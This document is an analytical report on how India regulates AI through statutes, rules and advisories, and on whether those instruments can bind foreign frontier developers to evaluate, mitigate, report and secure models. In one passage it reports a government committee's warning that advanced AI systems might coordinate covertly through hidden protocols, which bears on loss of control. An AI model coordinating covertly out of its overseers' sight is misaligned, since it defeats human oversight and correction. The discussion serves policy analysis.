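# Advisories or statute: how India regulates AI risk, and whether its rules can bind foreign frontier developers

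## Background: statutes, rules and advisories in India

India has no Act of Parliament devoted to artificial intelligence (AI). Its central government regulates AI with older statutes, chiefly the Information Technology Act, 2000 (IT Act), with rules that ministries make under those statutes, and with letters, guidelines and committee reports that set out what officials expect of companies. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) leads on AI policy. Its first binding rules specific to AI came into force on 20 February 2026. They cover realistic synthetic audio, images and video and, according to *AI laws and regulation in India* by the law firm CMS, apply only to intermediaries, roughly the companies that carry or store other people's messages and posts.

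The companies that train the most capable AI models are nearly all American or Chinese. India's ability to make them test a model, report an accident or guard against theft depends on whether it uses a statute, a rule or an advisory, whom that instrument binds, and what a company loses by ignoring it.

### The ladder of instruments

An Act, or statute, ranks above rules and advisories. Parliament passes it, and only Parliament can amend it. An Act can create an offence, set a fine, or found a regulator and give it powers. Courts can strike down a provision that breaches the Constitution, as the Supreme Court did in 2015 with section 66A of the IT Act, which made it a crime to send offensive messages. Police kept opening cases under the section after the ruling, and the Court later ordered them to stop, according to AZB & Partners' *Reforming Cyber Law* (2025).

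Section 87 of the Information Technology Act lets the central government make rules, which lawyers call delegated legislation, "to carry out the provisions of this Act" by publishing them in the Official Gazette. The text is on the page *Section 87 in The Information Technology Act, 2000* in Indian Kanoon, a free database of Indian law. The section lists forty subjects for rules, many of them about electronic signatures and tribunals. The list includes the guidelines that intermediaries must observe, but not the testing of software before release. The government must lay each rule before both Houses of Parliament for thirty days, and the two Houses can together change or cancel it. The rule has force in the meantime, and cancelling it does not undo what officials have already done. A court can quash a rule that goes further than the Act allows.

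Where the Act sets no specific penalty for breaking a rule, section 45 allows a penalty of up to ₹1 lakh (₹100,000, roughly a thousand US dollars), plus compensation of up to ₹10 lakh from a company to the person affected. Both sums are negligible for a frontier AI company. They have applied since 30 November 2023, and MeitY's *Gazette Notifications regarding date of appointment* (2023) lists them beside the older ceiling of ₹25,000.

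Some agencies can also issue directions, which bind whoever receives them. The clearest example is CERT-In, the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team, which is the national agency for cyber incidents. Section 70B of the IT Act lets it publish guidelines and advisories on information security, which firms can disregard without penalty. The section also lets CERT-In demand information from, and give directions to, service providers, intermediaries, data centres, companies "and any other person". A direction can look much like an advisory, but refusing to comply with a direction or a demand for information carries up to a year in prison, a fine of up to ₹1 crore (₹10 million), or both.

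Financial regulators have binding powers over the firms they supervise. In February 2025 the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) made the firms it supervises responsible for every AI tool they use, including tools they buy from others, according to AZB & Partners' *India AI Regulatory Tracker* (2026). The duty falls on the stockbroker or the exchange, not on the company that built the model.

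Advisories, voluntary guidelines and official reports rank lowest. A ministry needs no statutory power to issue an advisory, and breaching one is not in itself an offence. MeitY's AI advisories of March 2024 and the India AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 both belong in this category. The 2025 guidelines are not binding, unlike the guidelines that the IT Act requires intermediaries to observe. The Act refers to guidelines that the government "may prescribe", and in an Indian statute to prescribe means to make rules.

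### Safe harbour, step by step

Most of the leverage MeitY has over technology companies comes from one provision, section 79 of the IT Act. Parliament added the present exemption by amending the Act in 2008, and the government spelled out its conditions in rules of 2011 and again in 2021, as PRS Legislative Research's *Rules and Regulations Review* explains. The 2021 set, with its later amendments, is what people mean by the IT Rules. The wording in Indian Kanoon's *Section 79 in The Information Technology Act, 2000* works like this:

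1. An intermediary is not liable for third-party information that it hosts or makes available. If a user posts a defamatory video, the victim can sue the user but not the platform.
2. The immunity covers only a fairly passive role. Either the company does no more than provide access to a system on which other people's information travels or sits, or it does not start the transmission, choose who receives it, or select or modify what it contains.
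3. The company must also observe "due diligence" and the prescribed guidelines, which means the IT Rules.
4. The immunity goes if the company helped to bring about the unlawful act. It also goes if the company learns of unlawful material, or the government notifies it of some, and it fails to remove the material quickly.

Intermediaries' due diligence duties have expanded over time. Since February 2026, an intermediary must remind users of its rules at least once every three months, SCC Online (2026) reports. It must also take down unlawful content within three hours of a government or court direction, and within two hours for some material, such as deepfakes and intimate images shared without consent. Services that let people make or share synthetic media must label it and use technical measures to block unlawful synthetic media.

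A company that fails in any of this may face the small catch-all penalty in section 45, but its main risk is losing its immunity. Under Rule 7 (Indian Kanoon, *Section 7 in Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code)*), section 79(1) stops applying and the company can be punished under any other applicable law. In the earlier example of the defamatory video, safe harbour would defeat the victim's claim against the platform. Without it, the victim could sue the platform but would still have to prove defamation, and a prosecutor would still have to prove an offence. Losing the immunity has no effect if no user posts anything unlawful. Firstpost's *IT Rules 2021 explained* adds that a ban from India is unlikely.

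For a very large platform the exposure is still serious, because some of its many millions of posts will always be unlawful. This exposure helps give a "non-binding" letter weight. The IT Rules are loosely worded in places (technical measures, for instance, must be "reasonable and appropriate"), and MeitY both drafts the rules and writes letters explaining how it reads them. A platform that ignores a letter is relying on a court to read the rules differently. Complying is usually the safer choice, because the platform will learn the court's reading only later, in a lawsuit or criminal case about a particular post, and the same lapse may have affected many others.

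Platforms could contest MeitY's advisories or delay acting on them without any clearly defined legal consequence, ThePrint's *Comply or lose safe harbour* (2026) reported. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, the ministry did not thoroughly enforce its AI advisories. To address this, MeitY proposed a draft Rule 3(4) in March 2026, published in *Inviting feedback/comments of stakeholders on the Draft amendments* (2026). The rule would make compliance with the ministry's written advisories, codes of practice and guidelines part of due diligence. Each document would have to name its legal basis, state whom it covers and stay consistent with the Act and the rules. MeitY called the change a clarification. The Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital-rights group, told ThePrint that platforms would respond with "over-compliance and over-censorship". In August an official said the ministry might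 bring this rule into force separately from the rest of the draft, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026).

The government has continued to send letters to companies. Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026) reports that at the start of December 2026 MeitY called on platforms to pass government takedown notices on to the affected users. A month earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre asks OTT platforms, news sites to time-stamp visuals* (2026), the government wrote to streaming services and news sites about nine areas of concern, including AI-generated content, and told them to follow existing IT law.

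All this works only on companies that have legal immunity to lose, and officials have begun to question which companies deserve it. Hindustan Times' *Centre questions Meta's 'intermediary' status over Facebook, Instagram ads* (2026) reported that the government challenged Meta's standing as an intermediary in September 2026 over advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. In November the government was considering whether to make platforms liable for content that their algorithms promote, according to Business Standard's *Govt weighs removing 'blanket protection' for social media platforms* (2026). The government told Parliament in July that the status of chatbots depends on the service, according to ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026).

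### How foreign models reach Indian users

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, hold a conversation and analyse a contract without separate training for each task. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the Chinese ones include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. Indian companies also train models, but less capable ones.

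A model trained in California can reach somebody in Pune by several routes, and the legal relationships differ in each.

- **Chat app.** The user opens the developer's own website or phone app and accepts its terms. Developer and user deal with each other directly.
- **Paid programming interface.** An Indian business sends text to the developer's servers and pays for the answers. The developer has a customer in India but may know nothing about the people that customer serves.
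- **Cloud reseller.** A large cloud company offers the model alongside storage and computing power. The Indian buyer's contract is with the cloud company, which may well have a subsidiary and data centres in India even where the developer has neither.
- **Indian product built on top.** A bank's help assistant or a tutoring app calls a foreign model in the background, through a programming interface or a reseller. Its users may never learn which model answered them.

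Some developers, including several Chinese ones, also publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone can then download the model and run it in India without further involvement from the developer.

The developer deals directly with the Indian public only through the chat app. In the other cases, a regulator can usually instruct a firm that is easier to reach, but that firm did not run the tests, does not hold the weights, and can do little about how the developer trained the model.

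Foreign developers can also cite their location abroad to contest a court's jurisdiction. The news agency ANI sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in the Delhi High Court in November 2024, and the case was still pending in July 2026. AZB & Partners' tracker lists among OpenAI's arguments that it has no physical presence in India, that its servers are abroad, and that the court lacks jurisdiction. A sales office in India would weaken the first argument, but the training runs, test results and weights, which a safety regulator would most want to inspect, would still be outside the country.

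### Four frontier safety duties

Proposals for regulating frontier developers differ a good deal in detail, but four duties make up the core:

- **Evaluate** the model for dangerous capabilities, by setting it tasks that show, for example, whether it can break into computer systems or help somebody make a biological weapon.
- **Reduce** the risks that the evaluation finds, with safeguards, restricted access or a delayed release.
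- **Report** serious incidents to an authority.
- **Secure** the model against theft, since a thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the developer's safeguards.

The test for any Indian instrument is whether it can make a developer based abroad do one or more of these things.

Rules on unlawful content, bias and deepfakes set out who must label, remove or take responsibility for something a system has produced, such as a fake video or a discriminatory answer, whereas the frontier duties apply to the model itself and mostly come due before anyone has been harmed. A platform could label every synthetic video correctly even if the model behind it had never been tested for its ability to attack a power grid.

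According to CMS, the February 2026 rules require services to block synthetic content relating to explosives, arms or ammunition. The rules define synthetic content as only audio, images and video, so written bomb-making instructions from a chatbot fall outside this requirement. Where the requirement does apply, the service must block the item, but nobody has to assess the model for dangerous capabilities.

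### Timeline, December 2023 to December 2026

Most of the dates up to May 2026 come from AZB & Partners' tracker, and the ministerial statements of June and July come from CMS. The date of the privacy rules comes from the *Insight Brief on DPDP Rules* by DSCI, an industry body for data protection.

| Date | Event | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| 26 December 2023 | MeitY tells platforms to apply the existing IT Rules to deepfakes | Advisory |
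| 15 March 2024 | MeitY replaces its AI advisory of 1 March with a milder one | Advisory |
| February 2025 | SEBI makes the firms it regulates answerable for the AI they use | Binding regulations |
| 13 August 2025 | The Reserve Bank of India publishes its report on AI in finance | Guidance |
| 5 November 2025 | MeitY issues the India AI Governance Guidelines | Voluntary |
| 13 November 2025 | The government publishes rules under the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 | Binding, in stages |
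| 20 February 2026 | IT Rules on synthetic media take effect | Binding on intermediaries |
| 30 March 2026 | MeitY proposes to make compliance with its advisories a condition of safe harbour | Draft, revised 21 April |
| April 2026 | CERT-In warns organisations about cyberattacks that use frontier AI | Advisory |
| 5 May 2026 | SEBI warns market firms about AI tools, such as Anthropic's Mythos, that find software flaws | Advisory |
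| 10 June 2026 | The IT minister says India needs a new law on AI | Statement |
| 9 July 2026 | A senior MeitY official says drafting will begin soon | Statement |
| 29 July 2026 | The government tells Parliament that a chatbot's intermediary status depends on the service | Statement |
| 4 November 2026 | Business Standard reports plans to narrow safe harbour | Under discussion |
| 6 December 2026 | The promised consultation paper on an AI law has still not appeared | Pending |

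## The case for advisories, and the objection that they have no legal force

A ministry can write an advisory in days, without a vote in Parliament, an entry in the Official Gazette or a public consultation, and can send a second if the first causes problems. This speed is useful for AI, because a chatbot can reach millions of people within weeks of its launch and a rule written for one year's models may not fit the next year's. MeitY justifies its advisories more modestly, as reminders of the duties platforms already have under the IT Act and the IT Rules and explanations of how those duties apply to a new technology.

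MeitY still uses advisories to act quickly. In October 2026, with protests under way, it urged platforms to act quickly on misleading content and to add labels and context, while staying within the Act and the rules (Hindustan Times, *MeitY urges platforms to act quickly on misleading content amid protests*, 2026). But officials used an order when they wanted to be sure of the result. At about the same time, the government extended by three days an order against Bitchat, a messaging app that works over Bluetooth.

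Ordinary rule-making is slower than issuing an advisory, though not always by much. According to AZB & Partners, MeitY published its draft rules on synthetic media on 22 October 2025 and the final version on 10 February 2026, so making binding rules with public comment took about sixteen weeks. An advisory saves perhaps three months. The ministry's two AI advisories of March 2024 show the risk of skipping public comment.

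### From the deepfake advisory to the permission clause

The first AI advisory was the mildest. After a deepfake video of the actor Rashmika Mandanna spread in November 2023, MeitY told platforms on 26 December to explain to users, in plain language, what content the IT Rules forbid. This was mostly a reminder, but MeitY wanted platforms to inform users about the terms at every login, while the rules at the time required it once a year.

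In February 2024 a user asked Google's Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, and Gemini replied that some experts had described his policies as fascist. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior IT minister, wrote on X that the answer broke several provisions of criminal law and Rule 3(1)(b) of the IT Rules, which lists the kinds of content platforms must try to keep out. Google said Gemini could be unreliable on politics and current events. Chandrasekhar replied that unreliability did not exempt a company from the law.

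A week later, MeitY sent the whole industry a two-page letter, *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024), dated 1 March. Without naming Google, the ministry told all "intermediaries / platforms" that they could offer "under-testing / unreliable" AI models to Indian users only with the "explicit permission of the Government of India" and a label warning that the output might be wrong. Companies had 15 days to report what they had done. MeitY did not explain how to apply for permission, which office would decide, or how much testing was enough.

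Start-up founders objected at once. On 4 March Chandrasekhar posted on X that the permission requirement was for large platforms and would not apply to start-ups. He also described permission, labelling and consent as an insurance policy for companies that consumers might otherwise sue. The letter itself contained no exemption for start-ups, so for eleven days small AI companies had conflicting guidance on whether to seek permission.

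On 15 March MeitY replaced the letter. The table compares the two versions, using the text of the first and the summary of the second in *Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models*, a note by the Indian law firm JSA, and in AZB & Partners' tracker.

| Subject | Letter of 1 March | Letter of 15 March |
|---|---|---|
| Under-tested or unreliable models | Government permission before release, plus a warning label | Warning to users only |
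| Bias | Platforms must not permit bias or discrimination | Kept |
| Possible deepfakes and misinformation | Label or permanent metadata that can identify the originator | Kept, and extended to whoever alters the material |
| Unlawful content | Content barred by the IT Rules or the IT Act | Also content barred by any other law |
| Status report | Due within 15 days | Dropped |
| Criminal law | Warning of possible prosecution | Kept |

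The second letter set lighter requirements for AI models and slightly broader rules on content. JSA note that it also covered all intermediaries and platforms. This undid the minister's exemption for small firms, although by then they no longer had to seek permission.

It is hard to say what the letters changed. No company appears to have announced that it applied for permission during the two weeks the clause stood. Google restricted the election questions Gemini would answer, in India and elsewhere, and attributed this to caution before the year's elections. The row with the ministry may have contributed, but a general election five weeks away gave Google enough reason to do this anyway.

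The ministry revised its advisory within a fortnight, which supports its claim that it can correct advisories quickly. This is weaker evidence for advisories as a method, because consultation usually catches this kind of mistake. Start-ups could easily have told officials that the meaning of "under-testing" was unclear. JSA found that the second letter still did not define the term or specify what would count as an acceptable label.

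### Which power did the ministry use?

Apar Gupta, a lawyer who founded the Internet Freedom Foundation, and Pranesh Prakash, a co-founder of the Centre for Internet and Society, were among those who argued that no provision of Indian law empowers MeitY to issue such letters. The heading of the 1 March letter refers to due diligence under the IT Act and the IT Rules, but the ministry cited no section in the two-page letter that allows it to license AI models. The law firm JSA likewise wrote that the unclear legal basis "raises questions about its enforceability and binding value".

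The general principle favours the critics. An Indian ministry may give advice on any subject within the central government's field, but it can restrict a constitutional right only if a law authorises it. In *Bijoe Emmanuel v. State of Kerala* (1986), a school had expelled children for not singing the national anthem. The Supreme Court held that departmental circulars, which are much like advisories, could not limit free expression without a statutory basis.

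MeitY's best reply relies on section 79, which makes safe harbour conditional on due diligence. A platform that ignores a written warning from the responsible ministry has arguably not been diligent, whatever the warning's formal status. This argument is stronger for some clauses of an advisory than for others.

The case for advisories is fairly strong for unlawful content. Rule 3(1)(b) already requires platforms to make reasonable efforts against such content, and MeitY needs no special power to point to an existing rule. But MeitY overstated the duty when it told platforms to "ensure" that AI tools do not permit unlawful content, because a platform can make reasonable efforts and still fail to prevent it.

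The permission clause had no legal basis. No part of the IT Rules made a company's release of a model depend on government consent, and section 79 lets the government add to due diligence only by making rules. The status report requirement had no legal basis either. The IT Rules as they stood in 2024 also contained no general ban on biased output, and they did not require labels for synthetic media until the ministry added a binding rule in February 2026. The labelling rule is probably the best argument for advisories, because it shows that a ministry can try out a requirement by letter and make it a rule if it works. It also supports the critics' point that advisories have no legal force, since MeitY evidently thought a rule was needed.

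MeitY warned of penal consequences only for breaching "the provisions of the IT Act and/or IT Rules". It attached no penalty to ignoring the letter itself, and could not have done so. If a developer had released an under-tested model without permission on 2 March 2024, and its users had done nothing unlawful with it, the developer would have committed no offence that the letter identified.

Courts have also limited how the government can put platforms on notice. In *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015), which also struck down section 66A, the Supreme Court read section 79 to mean that an intermediary must act on content when a court orders it to or the government formally notifies it. The Global Network Initiative, a forum of companies and civil society groups, says in its *GNI Statement on India's Draft IT Amendment Rules 2026* that the aim was for such duties to come from legal instruments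 that can be challenged. A general letter to the industry about "unreliable" models does not notify anyone of a particular unlawful item.

### The fact-check ruling

Rules, the obvious alternative to advisories, can also fail in court, as a 2024 Bombay High Court case showed. In April 2023 the government had amended the IT Rules to create a fact-check unit. Platforms would have to make reasonable efforts not to host anything about the central government's business that the unit had identified as fake, false or misleading. Kunal Kamra, a comedian who satirises the government, challenged the amendment, as did associations of journalists and magazines.

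Two judges disagreed in January 2024. A third, Justice A. S. Chandurkar, sided with the challengers that September, and the court struck the amendment down. It held that the rule breached the constitutional guarantees of equality and free speech, that "fake, false or misleading" was too vague, and that the government had gone beyond what the IT Act allowed. Amnesty International's *Submission on Draft Amendments to the Information Technology* (2026) cites *Kunal Kamra v. Union of India* as established case law but also lists a case of that name among ongoing challenges, so a final ruling may be some way off.

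The part of the case most relevant to AI advisories is the government's losing argument that the fact-check rule forced nobody to remove anything. The government said a platform that ignored the unit would lose safe harbour only for that item and could still defend the post in court. The challengers answered that hardly any platform would take that risk for one user's joke, so the condition would work as censorship in practice. The court agreed that the rule would chill speech. Any attempt to use safe harbour to give force to a ministry's opinions has to answer that reasoning.

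A safety instruction would be easier to defend than a fact-check on politics, because requiring a company to protect its servers from thieves, for example, restricts nobody's speech. Article 19 of the Constitution also guarantees free speech only to citizens, so a foreign developer could not rely on it directly. It would have to argue that the ministry had exceeded its powers under the IT Act or had treated the developer arbitrarily. The case would then depend on whether the Act covers model safety at all.

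### The draft rule that would give advisories a penalty

On 30 March 2026 MeitY proposed to settle whether its advisories have legal force through Rule 3(4) of its draft Second Amendment Rules, which would make compliance with its written advisories part of due diligence. A platform that ignored an advisory would then risk losing its safe harbour under the rule itself, not only because a judge might think it careless.

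MeitY's original draft had four safeguards (written form, a cited legal basis, a stated scope, and consistency with the Act and the rules), and the revision of 21 April did not change them. ThePrint's *Govt pitches continuous on-screen label for AI-generated content, extends public feedback deadline* (2026) and Digital Policy Alert's *India* both report that the revision added a proposal to require labels on AI-generated video to stay on screen for the whole clip.

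A fifth limit, which has attracted less attention, comes from the drafting. Only advisories about the "implementation, interpretation or operationalisation" of requirements in Part II of the IT Rules, which covers intermediaries' due diligence, would bind. MeitY could elaborate on duties in Part II but, on the natural reading, could not create new ones.

Officials presented the draft as a matter of legal certainty, and their argument has some merit. The letter of 1 March 2024 would have fallen short of the draft's safeguards. Although it was in writing, it cited no provision for its permission clause, which was inconsistent with rules that required no permission. If the ministry had been required to state its legal basis, it might have noticed that it lacked one. S. Krishnan, the ministry's top civil servant, called the claims of censorship "a myth", according to Free Press Journal's *Centre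 Moves To Tighten IT Rules* (2026).

Almost all civil society groups opposed the draft. Human Rights Watch's *India proposed rules to expand online censorship* (2026) called for the government to withdraw it at once, as did Amnesty International, though both were at least as worried by a separate proposal to bring ordinary users who post about the news under government oversight. The sharpest objection to Rule 3(4) is that it bypasses Parliament. Rules must be laid before both Houses, but SFLC.in, a Delhi group of technology lawyers, points out in its *Initial Statement on the Draft Information Technology* that advisories need not be. A ministry could therefore make one rule requiring compliance with its advisories and never lay the advisories themselves. Lawyers call this sub-delegation, because Parliament gives the government the power to make rules and the government passes that power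 on to the officials who write advisories. The Internet Freedom Foundation argued, in ThePrint's *Meity moots IT rules tweaks to mandate platforms' compliance with advisories, SOPs* (2026), that the IT Act's rule-making powers do not support this.

The draft also does not address whether advisories must be published. Amnesty International warned that platforms might have to obey directions that the public cannot read. SFLC.in cited as a precedent the government's directions to install its Sanchar Saathi app on all phones, which SFLC.in says officials never published. A user whose post is removed because of an unpublished advisory would find it hard to challenge the removal or the advisory.

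SFLC.in also believes that an advisory like the one on AI models would bind if MeitY issued it after the rule took effect. That is probably right for the warnings about unlawful content and the labels on synthetic media, because Part II now covers both. It is doubtful for the requirement to get government permission, which should fail the condition that advisories be consistent with the Act. But ThePrint notes that no judge would have to approve a direction before it took effect, so a platform that thought an advisory inconsistent with the Act would have to disobey it at its own risk.

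At a closed meeting in April attended by Meta, Google, YouTube, Snapchat and ShareChat, company representatives asked whether they would now lose safe harbour if they ignored any written MeitY direction, according to ThePrint's *Govt to notify amendments to IT Rules by May-end* (2026). The senior official who spoke to the outlet in May promised clarification on their other concern, the line between publishers and users, but offered none on safe harbour. He put the number of emailed submissions at between 4,000 and 7,000. Nikhil Pahwa, who founded the news site MediaNama and attended a parallel meeting for civil society, described the amendments as "an infrastructure for mass censorship".

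The same official expected final rules by the end of May, but the text was still a draft on 1 July. The August proposal to bring Rule 3(4) into force separately had led to no reported notification by early December. Meanwhile, the ministry kept issuing ordinary advisories. Hindustan Times notes that the December one, on takedown notices, does not extend to blocking orders under section 69A, which the government uses to block content for security and public order. So for now, a MeitY advisory has the same legal force it had in March 2024.

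### Against the four frontier safety duties

The permission clause in MeitY's advisory of 1 March 2024 came closer to a duty to evaluate models than anything else the ministry has written to companies about AI, because a government that can refuse permission can demand test results first. But the ministry specified no tests, named no body to run them and defined no dangerous capability. It was concerned with chatbots that give wrong or offensive answers. It dropped the clause after two weeks. Draft Rule 3(4) would not bring the clause back, because Part II contains no model-testing requirement for an advisory to interpret.

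The letters' safeguards covered user warnings, labels and unlawful content. A platform that followed them would spread fewer deepfakes, but nothing in them would lead a developer to delay a release or restrict access because a model had turned out to be dangerous. A binding advisory could go a little further on unlawful content, for instance by describing what reasonable efforts mean when a user asks a chatbot for help with an explosive, but only for services that count as intermediaries.

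In March 2024, MeitY asked companies for a one-time status report on how they had complied with its advisory. This was not incident reporting, since MeitY did not ask companies, then or later, to notify it of accidents, misuse or theft. It dropped the report requirement along with the permission clause.

Draft Rule 3(4) is most useful for reporting and security, though hardly any of the argument about it concerns either. Part II already requires intermediaries to take reasonable measures to secure their computer systems and to report cybersecurity incidents to CERT-In. MeitY could plausibly issue an advisory explaining that reasonable measures include protecting the weights of a capable model, and that an attempt to steal them is a reportable incident. The advisory would have a legal basis because it would interpret an existing duty.

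Such an advisory would help most with companies that host other firms' models in India, such as cloud providers. It would reach a foreign developer only if the developer were itself an intermediary, and *AI Safe Harbour Rules* reports that since July the government has said this depends on what each service does. The penalty would also be a poor fit. A developer that left its weights unprotected would lose its immunity for what users post, which has nothing to do with the theft of weights, and would otherwise face only the small general penalty in section 45.

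## The case for existing laws and voluntary commitments

At the end of 2025, the Indian government's stated view was that existing laws could deal with most of the harm AI might do, and that companies should take further precautions voluntarily. The fullest statement of this view is *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), by Ravindran, Singh, Ghosh and colleagues, which MeitY released on 5 November 2025. Its drafting committee concluded that a separate AI law was "not needed given the current assessment of risks". S. Krishnan of MeitY called the policy a "conscious and deliberate approach of not leading with regulation", according to Amber Sinha's *India's New AI Governance Plan is Much Ado About Nothing* (2025).

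MeitY consulted far more widely on the guidelines than on its 2024 advisories. The government formed an advisory group under its Principal Scientific Adviser in 2023, and a subcommittee of that group wrote a draft, which MeitY published in January 2025. The draft received more than 2,500 submissions. In July MeitY appointed a committee to revise it, chaired by Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at IIT Madras who had also sat on the subcommittee. The other members came mostly from government, with a partner from the law firm Trilegal and a co-founder of iSPIRT, a software think tank. None came from a consumer or digital-rights group.

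### Regulating uses of AI

The committee wanted the government to regulate uses of AI through existing sector regulators, rather than regulate the technology itself. The Reserve Bank, for example, would deal with AI in banks, and SEBI with AI in the securities market.

General laws would cover much of the rest. The committee matched seven kinds of harm to Indian statutes. Impersonating somebody with a deepfake comes under the IT Act and the criminal code, and a false claim about an AI product comes under the Consumer Protection Act. The committee thought the government should amend existing laws that had gaps. For instance, it wanted India's ban on prenatal sex determination reviewed because AI models that read medical scans could reveal a foetus's sex.

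All seven harms arise from how somebody builds or uses a particular system, rather than from a dangerous capability of the model itself, such as skill at breaking into computers. The committee did list cyberattacks and loss of control among the risks of AI, but a general-purpose model belongs to no sector, so it is unclear which regulator would check it for either.

Seven principles, adapted from a Reserve Bank report, guide the scheme. The most contested is "All other things being equal, responsible innovation should be prioritised over cautionary restraint." Read literally, this means a regulator should choose the less restrictive of two equally protective policies, but it does not settle the choice when the stricter policy would prevent more harm. The committee's advice to regulators has more practical effect. It advises them to avoid mandatory approvals and licences unless they consider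 these necessary, and to give priority to "real and present harm" and to threats to life, livelihood or well-being. MeitY's permission clause of March 2024 would have had trouble meeting that standard.

The committee proposed four mechanisms:

- **Graded liability.** A company's responsibility would depend on its role, the risk it could have anticipated and the care it took. A bank that tested its lending software and missed a rare fault would owe less than one that never tested. The committee did not draft the liability rules. It asked the government to amend the IT Act to clarify how the Act applies to developers, deployers and users.
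- **An incident database.** Companies, public bodies and individuals would report harms to a national system linked to smaller databases that sector regulators could run. Companies could report in confidence and without fear of penalties, and officials would use the reports to work out which risks matter most in India.
- **Governance bodies.** An AI Governance Group, chaired by the Principal Scientific Adviser, would coordinate ministries and regulators. A Technology and Policy Expert Committee would advise it, and the IndiaAI Safety Institute would supply technical expertise. Enforcement would stay with the existing regulators.
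- **Human oversight.** In critical sectors, people would review or override AI decisions at important points. Where systems act too fast for that, as in automated share trading, operators would use circuit breakers that halt the system automatically.

The oversight proposal is the committee's main answer to loss of control. The committee took this problem more seriously than its critics tend to acknowledge, and warned that advanced systems might coordinate with each other through covert protocols. But its safeguards are for the operator of an exchange or a power grid to install. They could contain a misbehaving system there, without changing how the developer trained the model or what the same model does elsewhere.

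### What the government has built since

Because the guidelines are voluntary, the committee could only recommend human oversight and complaint procedures, even where it used words like "require" and "mandate".

Progress on the governance bodies was slow at first. *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), a summary dated 15 February from the government's Press Information Bureau, still listed the Governance Group and the expert committee as recommendations. A new AI governance body followed in April. The incident database was also still a plan in February, although the Telecommunication Engineering Centre, a government standards body, had drafted a reporting format for telecoms and critical digital infrastructure.

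The government moved faster on promoting AI. AIKosh, its public library of datasets and models, held 1,500 datasets in August 2025 and more than 9,500 by February 2026.

The binding rules on synthetic media that took effect that month seem to follow the committee's method, since they address a specific harm through a targeted change to existing rules. But the guidelines can't have done much to bring them about, because MeitY had published the draft rules two weeks before it released the guidelines.

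#### The IndiaAI Safety Institute

The IndiaAI Safety Institute predates the guidelines. The government set it up under the IndiaAI Mission, which also subsidises computing power and training, and no Act of Parliament defines its powers. The committee wanted the Institute to be the main body guiding the safe development and use of AI in India. The committee suggested ten functions for it, including researching emerging risks, drafting standards and test methods, advising companies, training officials and representing India in the international network of such institutes. It also said the Institute should test AI systems for risks.

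The committee asked the government for "adequate resources" and proposed a dedicated secretariat, but it did not name a budget. The Press Information Bureau repeated the request for resources three months later, so funding was apparently still unsettled.

The Institute's ten functions do not include a power to demand access to a model. It can download an open-weight model, or use a commercial one as any customer would. But it needs the developer's consent to test a model before release or without its safeguards, when tests for dangerous capabilities are most useful.

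At the first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, governments and companies agreed to state-led testing of new models before release (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026, in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection from the think tank Carnegie India). India joined the Bletchley declaration, so its Institute has a reasonable basis for asking developers to allow such testing, but it has no remedy if a company refuses.

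### The New Delhi Frontier Commitments

In February 2026 India hosted the fourth summit in the series that began at Bletchley, and used it to seek promises from frontier developers. The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments on 19 February. Singh and colleagues count thirteen signatories. The Asia Group's *India's AI Trajectory From Consensus to Capability* (2026), a consultancy's analysis, names eleven, none of them Chinese: Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon and Canada's Cohere from abroad, and Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket from India.

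The signatories made two voluntary promises. The first was to publish anonymised, aggregated information about how people use their AI systems. Vaishnaw said this would support "evidence-based policy making on jobs, skills and economic transformation", according to Rediff's *AI Impact Commitments in New Delhi*. The second was to improve the testing of their models in different languages and cultural settings, especially underrepresented ones.

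The usage information is due by the next summit, in Geneva in 2027, so no company has yet missed a deadline. The Asia Group expects companies to report progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary disclosure scheme that grew out of the G7. In *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva*, the non-profit Partnership on AI promises to track what signatories of all the summit commitments have done. India has no enforcement role in either arrangement.

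The language pledge is the more useful of the two for safety. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) calls it a "massive step forward", but warns that it could become a box-checking exercise. A health benchmark translated from English may leave out the questions about tuberculosis that Indian patients would ask. Companies that give researchers access to their models can also choose who evaluates those models, so the paper recommends independent tests involving safety institutes. Companies could use the same multilingual testing to check whether a model that refuses a dangerous request in English also refuses it in Tamil, but the pledge does not require this.

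Nolan (2026) reported in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long argued for AI safety rules, hoped the commitments would lead to binding international agreements. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter regulation, told Nolan that delegates had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control "in the corridors" but that none of these topics reached the official outcome.

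The wording of the summit declarations supports Brakel. Singh and colleagues count fifteen uses of the word "safety" in the Bletchley declaration, fourteen in Seoul's in 2024, six in Paris's in 2025, and none in New Delhi's. They note that the Indian hosts preferred "secure and trusted AI" and won much wider support, including from the United States and Britain, which had both refused to sign in Paris.

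### Set against the four duties

| Duty | 2025 guidelines | New Delhi commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate | Companies report on risks of harm in India; the Safety Institute tests systems it can get access to | Tests in more languages and cultural settings, with no mention of dangerous capabilities |
| Reduce | Human oversight, circuit breakers and monitoring, chiefly in critical sectors | Nothing |
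| Report | Confidential, penalty-free incident database | Usage statistics, but not incidents |
| Secure | Systems "secure by design" and common cybersecurity standards, with nothing specific on theft of model weights | Nothing |

The guidelines touch on all four duties, but usually as they apply to the company that uses a model. The New Delhi commitments apply directly to frontier developers but commit them to very little on safety.

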